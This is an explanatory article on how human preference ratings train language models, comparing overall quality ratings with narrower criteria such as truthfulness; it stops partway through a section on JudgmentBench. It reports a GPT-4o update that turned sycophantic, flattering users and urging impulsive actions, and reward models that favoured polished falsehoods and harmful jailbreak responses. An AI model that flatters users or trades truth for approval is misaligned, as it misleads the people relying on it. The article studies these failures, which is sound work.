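# Overall quality ratings and narrower criteria in preference-based AI training

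## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Raters, usually paid contractors, compare several responses to the same request or give each one a score. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher predicted ratings. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as heavily dependent on such human labels.

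The outcome depends on what raters think they are judging. Developers have often asked for an overall rating, a single choice or score for how good a response is as a whole, using a word such as "quality", "helpful" or "better". People read those words differently, and a response can be good in one respect and bad in another. Some have proposed asking about narrower properties, such as whether a response is true or whether it is morally good or bad, but researchers disagree about whether that would help.

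Suppose someone asks a language model, "Does vitamin C prevent colds?", and the model produces three answers. Answer A says accurately and plainly that it doesn't for most people, though taking it regularly may make a cold slightly shorter. Answer B gives a confident, well-organised explanation of the immune system over several paragraphs, but falsely claims that a daily supplement halves the number of colds an ordinary adult catches. Answer C contains the same facts as A but insults the person for asking. Raters make this kind of judgment thousands of times, deciding which answer is best and by how much.

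### From judgements to a reward

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in documents from the internet, which is a different goal from answering a question well. Training it to imitate good human writing only partly corrects for this difference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training does not distinguish between a serious error, such as making up a fact, and a trivial one, such as picking the wrong synonym.

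*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses. About 40 hired contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and a reward model learned from these pairs to assign any response a single number. Finally, the language model responded to some 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each response in place of the contractors. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

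Almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices and keeps scores as supplementary data, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a current course on RLHF, even though a score would seem to carry more information. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early version of the OpenAI project used ratings from 1 to 10. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model under training changed. When most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, quality checks could miss careless raters. Having raters choose the best of several responses removed most of these problems. Developers use such preferences mainly where there is no right answer to check against. For mathematics or code, they can reward a correct solution directly, and some training scores responses against a rubric, a written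 list of criteria.

The step from choices to numbers rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward $r$ and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Turned round, the formula yields the reward gap from the raters' choices:

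$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

Training penalizes the reward model by $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ on each pair, where $r_w$ is the reward of the response the rater chose and $r_l$ is the reward of the other. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant that made the average reward of their contractors' demonstrations zero.

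If 60% of raters prefer answer B to answer A (the percentages here are invented), the reward model should learn a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, in favour of B. If different instructions, such as a request to look up the facts and pick the more accurate answer, lead 90% of raters to prefer A, the gap becomes $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, about 2.20, in favour of A. The answers are the same in both cases, but changing the instructions reverses which one training favours and makes the gap about five times as large.

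The formula also discards the reasons behind a choice. A 60–40 split produces 0.41 whether the raters hold two firm and opposed ideas of "better" or are all half guessing with a slight lean towards B. Some interfaces record how strongly a rater prefers one response, but developers do not always use this information. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper, dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

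A small gap can still have a large effect on what the finished model writes. During the last step, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour, so the quantity that training raises is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. (Without it, Ziegler and colleagues' model, which they were training towards cheerful text, produced strings of disconnected happy words.) They also give the best possible solution to this problem: the probability of each response is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If A and B start out equally likely and B leads by 0.41, the odds of B against A at that optimum are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to one. Stiennon and colleagues used values of $\beta$ between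 0.35 and 0.05. At 0.1 the odds come to about 58 to one, and at 0.05 to more than 3,000 to one. Actual training may stop short of the optimum, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues, but the arithmetic shows the tendency. Users would not receive B six times in ten, in proportion to the raters' votes. They could receive it nearly every time.

### What raters have been told to judge

Early work on summaries relied on a general idea of quality. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four summaries, and the first criterion was that it "is useful and a good summary in general". The summary also had to state the important points accurately and make sense on its own, and raters were told to penalize any information that wasn't in the original. The resulting model, trained on 60,000 human labels, mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts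 and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers, however, concluded that the raters had evaluated something other than the intended quality, possibly because checking for copied sentences is a quick way to check for accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, responded with closer supervision and longer instructions. They named six dimensions of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They asked raters to give more weight to those near the top of the list, but acknowledged that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Raters could still disagree about these trade-offs. In one hard case, seven people compared two summaries of a post by an anxious bride-to-be. Four chose a summary that misstated what she had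 written, and three chose an accurate one that missed the essence of the post. For evaluation, the team also collected scores from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and "overall quality", which could include anything else the rater felt was important. The guidelines for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) put coverage of the important information first among three main criteria, but still left raters to decide how important a detail was.

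General-purpose assistants needed broader terms. In an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task and shows suitable sensitivity. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of uncertainty, including about itself. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory and refuses to help with dangerous acts. The researchers chose the words partly because they are easy to remember, and called them "subtle and ambiguous criteria" that would sometimes conflict. They considered honesty the most objective of the three and expected ideas of harm to vary across people and cultures. The three criteria do at least separate the vitamin C answers, because B fails on honesty, while C is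 accurate but fails on tone.

InstructGPT's instructions to raters replaced "honest" with "truthful". Honesty concerns whether a model asserts what it believes, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to read a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. When labelling the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI reversed this order and told raters that for most tasks "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful". Raters could still prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

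The vitamin C question is a medical one, so the evaluation rules favour A over B. A conscientious rater who found B more useful could have chosen it under the training priorities. OpenAI explained the difference by saying that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model when to refuse, and it left those design decisions to later work.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. Bai and colleagues "simply let" crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves, hoping that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, tightly controlled one. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgements separately. In one task, people sought help from the model and chose the "more helpful and honest" response; in the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers told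 crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

Little is publicly known about the instructions that replaced these. Lambert says that the instructions a laboratory agrees on with its data supplier normally stay inside the laboratory. Academic papers of the period were often vague too. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) found that work aiming at "high-quality" outputs rarely discussed whether people agree on what that means, although other papers named more specific attributes.

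### Reliability and validity

Developers usually check their ratings by measuring how often people agree on them. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, raters made the same choice as researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. They called this poor compared with the other two projects, although the tasks differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

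All of these numbers concern reliability, the consistency of ratings between raters or for one rater over time. Validity is how well a rating measures the property its designers want to measure. Suppose ten people are asked whether A or B is more truthful, and nine choose B, which is false, because it reads like the work of an expert. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 36 agree, which is 80% and higher than any figure in the last paragraph. The reward model would nevertheless learn a gap of about 2.20 in favour of the false answer. Adding a hundred more raters would not help if they shared the same habit, because averaging removes random error but not a shared mistake.

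Whether a rating is valid also depends on the property being measured. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the copying model and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, respectively, far more than for the models that paraphrased. The ratings had tracked accuracy tolerably well, but they had been a poor measure of what the researchers considered a good summary.

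Bai and colleagues found a case close to answer B when they tested their reward model on examples written by Anthropic researchers. A user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed but gets the numbers wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270, which is how many a candidate needs to win. The reward model scored the second reply much higher. This is limited evidence about raters, because the reward model had trained only on machine-written responses and the honest reply, unlike answer A, was unhelpful. But in all three test cases where the reward model was most confidently wrong, it scored a polished, misleading answer above a frank admission of ignorance.

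Some researchers respond to these difficulties by proposing that people judge one named criterion at a time, such as truthfulness or ethical valence (how morally good or bad a response is), so that each number has a clearer meaning. Others defend the overall rating, arguing that people can weigh a whole response in ways that no list of criteria captures, and that adding up separate scores may lose what made the response good. Still others would hold off training on either kind of rating until someone has tested what the ratings measure, using responses with known properties.

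## The case for rating separate criteria instead of quality

The argument for separate ratings has five premises:

1. "Quality" has no fixed meaning.
2. Raters fill it with different properties and give those properties different weights.
3. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so it blends their standards into one number.
4. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever the blend rewards by mistake.
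5. Narrower questions, such as whether a response is true, remove much of the ambiguity.

If all five premises hold, a developer who wants truthful answers should ask raters about truth and keep those ratings separate from ratings of other qualities. Each premise has some supporting evidence, though several of the studies also suggest other remedies.

### "Quality" has no fixed meaning

The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used the term "empty signifier" for a word without a fixed referent, which different groups can fill with their own meaning. The campaign slogan "change" is an example, because voters who want different things can all support it. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to "alignment", the usual name for making AI systems behave as people want. Hardly anyone objects to aligning a model with human values, but the phrase leaves open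 which values and whose. Once a developer starts collecting ratings, someone has to decide what counts, and the raters will decide for themselves if the instructions don't specify it.

Kirk and colleagues write about "alignment", but their analysis also applies to "quality", because they treat general notions of "goodness" and "quality" as an early way of turning alignment into data. They sort datasets by two decisions the developer makes. The first is whether to ask raters a broad question ("which output is better?") or name specific properties, such as honesty. The second is whether to define the terms in detailed guidelines, so that all raters apply the same meaning, or let each rater interpret them.

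How broad a question to ask raters and whether to define its terms are separate decisions. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, asks a broad question without defining "better". Stiennon and colleagues also asked a broad question, which summary was best, but explained at length what makes a summary good. A Google team chose safety, quality and informativeness as its targets and defined each of them. Bai and colleagues chose helpfulness and harmlessness and left crowdworkers to interpret them.

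The Stiennon and Bai examples complicate the argument that raters should judge separate criteria because "quality" is vague. A developer can clarify "best" by defining it, without splitting the rating. Splitting the rating doesn't by itself make it clearer, since "harmless" is no clearer than "good" when nobody defines it. The vagueness of "quality" is therefore a reason to write definitions, and only indirectly a reason to ask separate questions.

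Kirk and colleagues also see a use for broad questions, which can pick up important behaviour that nobody thought to list. They recommend such questions when a developer cannot reliably say which dimensions matter. The drawbacks are that the developer doesn't learn why people preferred a response, and raters may fall back on shortcuts such as length. Kirk and colleagues endorse none of the four combinations and ask only that developers say which one they have chosen.

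The vagueness of "quality" also matters less in easy cases. Kirk and colleagues expect people to disagree mostly about borderline cases. In the vitamin C example, raters can rank answer A above the insulting answer C without a definition of quality, but they will have trouble choosing between A and B.

### Raters fill the word with different properties

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied what people prefer in a response when they are given no criteria. They took about 5,200 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, each with a visitor's vote, chosen to cover different kinds of request, including advice, creative writing, code and unsafe queries. They defined 29 properties a response might have, including matters of style, such as being "friendly" or "lengthy", and of content, such as admitting limits, supporting the user's stance or containing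 no severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did almost all of the labelling.

For each pair and each property, the researchers recorded $\phi_i = +1$ if the first response did better, $-1$ if the second did, and 0 if they were level. They then fitted the weights $w_i$ that best predicted the votes:

$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{29} w_i \phi_i\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the reward gap split into 29 parts. The quantity $\sigma(w_i)$ is the chance that a response wins when it is ahead on property $i$ and tied on all the others. A value of 50% means the property makes no difference.

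Having fewer severe errors than the other response gave a 62.9% chance of winning a human vote, on average across the kinds of request. For moderate errors the figure was 52.5%, and for minor ones 49.0%, so voters hardly rewarded their absence. When GPT-4-Turbo did the choosing, the figures were 76.2%, 58.0% and 50.1%. People also disliked responses that admitted limits, and when they had expressed an opinion they favoured responses that supported it. (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had found a similarly low weight for factuality in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, in 2023.)

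The weight voters gave each property depended on the type of request. They gave the most weight to novelty in creative writing, to length in chat and value judgements, and to the absence of severe errors in knowledge questions. For unsafe requests, harmlessness was among the three properties voters rewarded least.

The researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with about 85% of the errors that GPT-4-Turbo had found, so the error figures contain some noise. GPT-4-Turbo may look more sensitive to errors partly because it was choosing between responses whose errors it had identified. A low weight on errors could also mean either that voters didn't care about a mistake or that they didn't notice it. Asking directly about truth might help someone who wasn't thinking about it, but would do little for someone who couldn't tell what was true.

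The study also pooled everyone's votes, so it shows that the average weights vary between tasks but not how much they vary between people. A defender of overall ratings can welcome the variation between tasks, since a short story should be original and a drug dose should be correct. A good judge adjusts the weights to the task without being told, while a developer with separate scores has to specify the adjustment. The findings count against overall ratings mainly where the weights look wrong for almost any purpose, as with the penalty for admitting limits.

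### The reward model blends different standards

When raters apply different standards, the reward model has no record of who applied which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context": anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It might be the rater's identity, a lapse of attention or the rater's reading of the instructions. Write $u(a,z)$ for the value of response $a$ to a rater whose hidden context is $z$, and suppose every rater picks the response with the higher value. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share across all the responses in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

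$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda counts, which come from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any value to any response. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value, $\bar{u}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$.

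Suppose that 60% of raters judge the vitamin C answers by how thorough they are, and value B one unit more than A. The other 40% think about what happens to someone who follows the advice, and value A ten units more than B. Score whichever answer a rater likes less as zero. The averages are then

$$\bar{u}(A) = 0.4 \times 10 = 4, \qquad \bar{u}(B) = 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$$

so A has the higher average by a wide margin. But B wins 60% of the comparisons. Counting each answer as tied with itself, B's Borda count is $(0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55$ and A's is 0.45. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.41 in favour of B, exactly as if the minority had cared no more than the majority. Raising their ten units to a thousand would change nothing, because a vote records which answer a rater prefers and not by how much.

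Adding a third answer can also reverse the Borda count's ranking of the first two. If answer C, the accurate but insulting one, is added, the 60% rank the three answers B, A, C, while the 40%, who care most about accuracy, rank them A, C, B. All the raters prefer A to C, but only 60% prefer B to C. A's Borda count becomes $(0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 \approx 0.63$ and B's becomes $(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 \approx 0.57$. The reward model now ranks A above B, although the same 60% still prefer B to A and no rater puts C first.

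Siththaranjan and colleagues give a higher-stakes example, in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but may keep low-income customers from learning about a way to pay for college.

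They also tested the effect on Anthropic's two sets of choices, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each set and a third on both together. Then they showed each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into a harmful answer. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Choices used in training | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Matches raters' choices on helpfulness |
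|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time, because jailbroken answers are usually more "helpful" than refusals. Anthropic had asked its raters about helpfulness and harm separately, but the merged training set did not record which question each rater had answered. Asking separate questions is therefore of little use unless the developer also keeps the answers separate.

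#### What one overall comparison reveals about one criterion

Even a single rater with steady standards gives only one vote on a response that has many properties. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, work out how much that vote reveals about any one of them. Let $\Delta_m$ be the gap between two responses on criterion $m$. A judge who compares them on that criterion alone prefers the first with probability

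$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m)$$

where $\beta$ (not the penalty strength that had the same symbol earlier) measures how closely the judge's choices follow the gap. A judge who makes an overall comparison gives each of $K$ criteria a weight $\alpha$, with the weights adding up to one. The probability becomes

$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big), \qquad Z_m = \sum_{\ell \neq m} \alpha_\ell \Delta_\ell$$

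The criterion of interest now counts only in proportion to its weight, and $Z_m$ adds the pull of everything else.

To put numbers on this, take $\beta = 1$ and the earlier case in which 90% of raters pick A as the more accurate answer, a truthfulness gap of 2.20. If truthfulness has a quarter of the weight in an overall judgement, it contributes only 0.55. The result then depends on the other criteria:

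| Pull of the other criteria ($Z_m$) | Raters choosing A overall | Effect on the truthfulness signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 towards A | 75% | Reinforced, but still below 90% |
| None | 63% | Weakened |
| 0.55 towards B | 50% | Cancelled |
| 0.96 towards B | 40% | Reversed |

The last row again shows the 60–40 vote for B. The reward model cannot learn from that vote that truthfulness counted in favour of A.

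Motwani and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, which indicates how precisely a set of observations can pin down an unknown quantity. For a single vote it equals $(p')^2 / [p(1-p)]$, where $p'$ is the rate at which the probability $p$ changes with the gap. Write $v = p(1-p)$, which is largest when a vote is evenly split. The information in an overall vote, as a share of the information in a vote on the criterion alone, is then

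$$I_{\text{hol}} / I_{\text{crit}} = \alpha_m^2 \times (v_{\text{hol}} / v_{\text{crit}})$$

When both votes are close to even, the ratio is about $\alpha_m^2$. With a weight of one quarter, that is 1/16, so about sixteen overall votes are needed to learn as much about the truthfulness gap as one vote on truthfulness. For the last row of the table, the ratio is about one sixth, because each additional vote in a nine-to-one split carries less information. These figures still overstate how informative the overall vote is, because they treat $Z_m$ as known, whereas in practice the reward model has to work out both parts from the same choice.

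Motwani and colleagues call this analysis informal, and their experiments used a language model as the judge. The derivation also gives both kinds of judgement the same $\beta$, but people may well be less consistent at judging truth than at saying which answer they like. If $\beta$ for the truthfulness question were a quarter of its value for the overall question, the sixteenfold advantage would disappear. The calculation also concerns only what a developer learns about one criterion. Someone who wants to know which answer is better overall, and who trusts the raters' weights, gets that directly from the overall vote.

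#### How much the blending matters

Blending does not always change the order of the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation independently to each response, preference learning still ranks the responses by their average values. Ordinary carelessness might meet that condition, but a consistent preference for thorough answers among one group of raters would not.

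The example with one unit and ten also assumes that raters always pick the answer they prefer, but real people waver when the difference is small. If their choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who favoured B by one unit would choose it about 73% of the time, while those who favoured A by ten units would choose A almost every time. B would then win $0.6 \times 0.73 \approx 44\%$ of the comparisons, and A would win the majority. So the strength of a preference can affect the votes, but only up to a point, since a gap of ten and a gap of a thousand both produce a nearly certain choice.

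The average is also a debatable target. It requires a common scale on which ten units for one person equal ten for another, and it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say "could be quite dangerous". They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Asking about truthfulness separately would not solve this, because a vote on truthfulness still doesn't record how large the rater thinks the difference is. Asking separately removes the confusion between criteria, but not any other differences between raters.

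A developer may also be able to separate the criteria after collecting overall ratings. Li and colleagues' fitted weights predicted about 80% of the choices for most of the judges they studied, but their method required a label for every property of every response, which amounts to collecting separate ratings from a machine. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no such labels and no new questions to raters. Their reward model estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single number, and a wide range is a sign that raters were applying conflicting standards. In one version, scoring responses by the bottom of their range cut the preference for harmful answers to jailbreaks from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

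### Training amplifies what the blend rewards by mistake

Small errors in the reward matter because training can magnify them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in a public reward model that OpenAssistant had trained partly on Anthropic's data. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to tag responses for two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 unintended ones, including eloquence and positive tone. The reward model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than otherwise comparable harmful text, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. It also scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher. When the researchers rewrote responses to sound more positive, its scores became more likely to conflict with the human choice.

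This supports the premise that reward models learn to reward traits nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence for separate ratings, because Anthropic's raters had been choosing by named criteria and eloquence still earned a reward. However, an earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on those raters' choices, gave eloquence 1.40 points, so training on them may have reduced the problem. Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs, which they attribute partly to ambiguous examples in the data.

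#### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

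OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

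OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations required before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

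A thumbs-up is the simplest kind of overall rating. It has no stated criterion, so a user may give one because an answer was correct or because it was flattering. Li and colleagues found that people favour responses that support their opinions, which suggests that such a signal would reward agreement. To that extent the episode fits the argument well, because an undefined judgement rewarded agreement and training produced more of it.

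The GPT‑4o episode does not show that separate criteria would have prevented the failure. OpenAI was already using several signals, and by its own account part of the problem was how they were weighted, a difficulty that separate ratings also create. Its explanation was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, and it reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The testers who came closest to catching the problem relied on a general impression, which favours overall judgement. A rating for sycophancy might have helped, but only if someone had thought to ask for it before the release. OpenAI also acknowledged in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects, so a model could still overdo a quality that has its own rating.

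Motwani and colleagues trained story-writing models for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. So optimisation can also go wrong when the target is narrow and clearly labelled. Their method deals with this by adding a new criterion every 100 steps while keeping the old ones in the reward.

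### Narrower questions remove much of the ambiguity

Several developers have built systems on the premise that "Is this true?" leaves a rater less to interpret than "Is this good?" DeepMind asked people whether its Sparrow model had broken particular rules, and Fine-Grained RLHF trained separate reward models for different kinds of error.

Narrower criteria leave raters less room to disagree than overall quality does, but how much less depends on the criterion. Anyone can see how long a response is, while people with different moral and political views will disagree about what counts as harmless. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged responses by named criteria, yet they agreed with researchers less often than the raters who picked the "best" summary for Stiennon and colleagues, though the two groups did different tasks.

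Motwani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that concrete criteria help. They had a model judge responses either by picking the better of two on a criterion or by giving each one a score. For fiction, switching from comparisons to scores reduced the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 73.9% to 55.7% on one benchmark. For health questions, the switch reduced the improvement over the starting model only from 14.6% to 13.4%. The researchers attribute this difference to the health criteria being easier to verify. A judge can check whether a response lists the side effects of a treatment it suggests, but whether a story has a clear plot is more a matter of opinion. If the same holds for people, the gain comes from making a question checkable, and replacing "quality" with another abstract noun would achieve little.

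A clear question can still be hard to answer. A rater asked whether answer B is true understands the question but may not know how many colds vitamin C prevents, and could judge by B's confident tone instead.

Separate ratings also change who decides how much each property matters. With an overall rating, the raters settle the trade-off between truth and thoroughness themselves, usually without explaining how. Kirk and colleagues point out that these raters are often a small and unrepresentative group, such as a few crowdworkers in the United States. With separate ratings, the developer has to set the balance, and can publish that decision so that others can debate it. If A leads by 2.20 on truthfulness and B leads on thoroughness, for example, the developer still has to choose which answer to train towards.

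## The case for keeping one overall judgement

Defenders of the overall rating would let raters decide what makes one response better than another. Much of their case comes from educational testing, where examiners debated marking schemes long before language models existed. They argue that people compare two things more reliably than they score one, and that experts recognise merits they could not have listed beforehand. They add that a fixed list of criteria leaves out whatever its author didn't foresee, and that filling it in takes longer than making a single choice.

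### Comparing two answers and scoring one

Suppose a strict rater would give answer A 6 out of 10 and answer B 4, while a lenient rater would give A 9 and B 8. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B wins by 8 to 6. A direct comparison avoids this mistake because each rater applies the same strictness to both answers.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to turn such choices into a scale in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927. He assumed that a person's impression of the same item varies from one occasion to the next, around a typical value $S$ and with a spread $\sigma$. Whichever item makes the better impression on a given occasion wins. The distance between two items is then

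$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions and $x_{12}$ converts the share of judgements favouring item 1 into standard deviations on a normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, and a share of 84% gives about 1.

The Bradley–Terry formula works in much the same way but assumes the same spread for every pair. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone used three specimens, here called X, Y and Z, to show why the spread matters. People's impressions of Y vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of X, and their impressions of Z vary 1.5 times as much as those of Y. If Y lies one X-sized spread above X, and Z lies one Y-sized spread above Y, judges will prefer Y to X 71% of the time and Z to Y 71% of the time. A reward model trained on those preferences would learn a gap of about 0.90 for both pairs,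 although the second distance is 1.5 times the first. So comparisons can put items in the right order but give the wrong distances between them.

Thurstone's law gives a way to build a scale from choices, but it doesn't establish that choosing is more reliable than scoring. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Thurstone with observing that it is, and cites later research on student essays in which comparison was more reliable than marking against a rubric and took less mental effort. The extra reliability could instead come from extra judges, a possibility Cambridge Assessment took up in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*. Many judges usually see each essay in a comparison exercise, whereas a single examiner would normally mark it.

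### Merits that nobody listed

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, made a different argument about university work with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and performances. He distinguished *a* quality, which is a property such as clarity, from *quality*, which belongs to the work as a whole. An examiner who grades "analytically" judges the work on each criterion in a preset list and adds up the weighted judgements. An examiner who grades "holistically" forms an impression of the whole work, attends to whatever stands out, and refers to criteria only after settling on a grade, to explain it.

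Sadler claims that the two methods would give many works different grades even if examiners made no mistakes. He argues that analytic grading often misses special characteristics that a well-managed holistic appraisal can capture. Suppose a fourth vitamin C answer, D, contains the same facts as A and adds a sentence on why so many people believe the opposite. A reader might think that sentence is the best part of any of the four answers. A rater with a list covering truth, completeness and tone would have nowhere to record it, but a rater choosing the better answer could pick D.

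Alastair Pollitt, who proposed comparative judgement as an alternative to marking examinations, similarly argued that a judgement of the whole performance is sometimes better than a sum of smaller ones. Cambridge Assessment's *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* reports that some critics think detailed mark schemes narrow teaching and learning to what earns marks. The same concern applies to language models, because training on a list of criteria does not reward a model for anything the list leaves out.

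Sadler excludes tasks whose criteria fully define quality, such as solving a technical problem when only the solution's effectiveness, efficiency and robustness count. His argument is also only about measuring overall quality, so a developer who wants to know whether answers are true can accept it and still ask raters about truth.

His question of which method comes closer to the true grade assumes that a true grade exists, but he also admits that there is no objective way to validate a teacher's judgement apart from some method of judging. An experiment comparing the methods therefore needs another source for the right answer.

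### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues did this by generating responses whose ranking they had fixed in advance. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, which the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large law firms. One task is to write an email explaining what a client may not do between signing a deal and closing it, and another is to write counter-arguments to a court brief. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, responded to each task at three levels: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt set the level for six properties together: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

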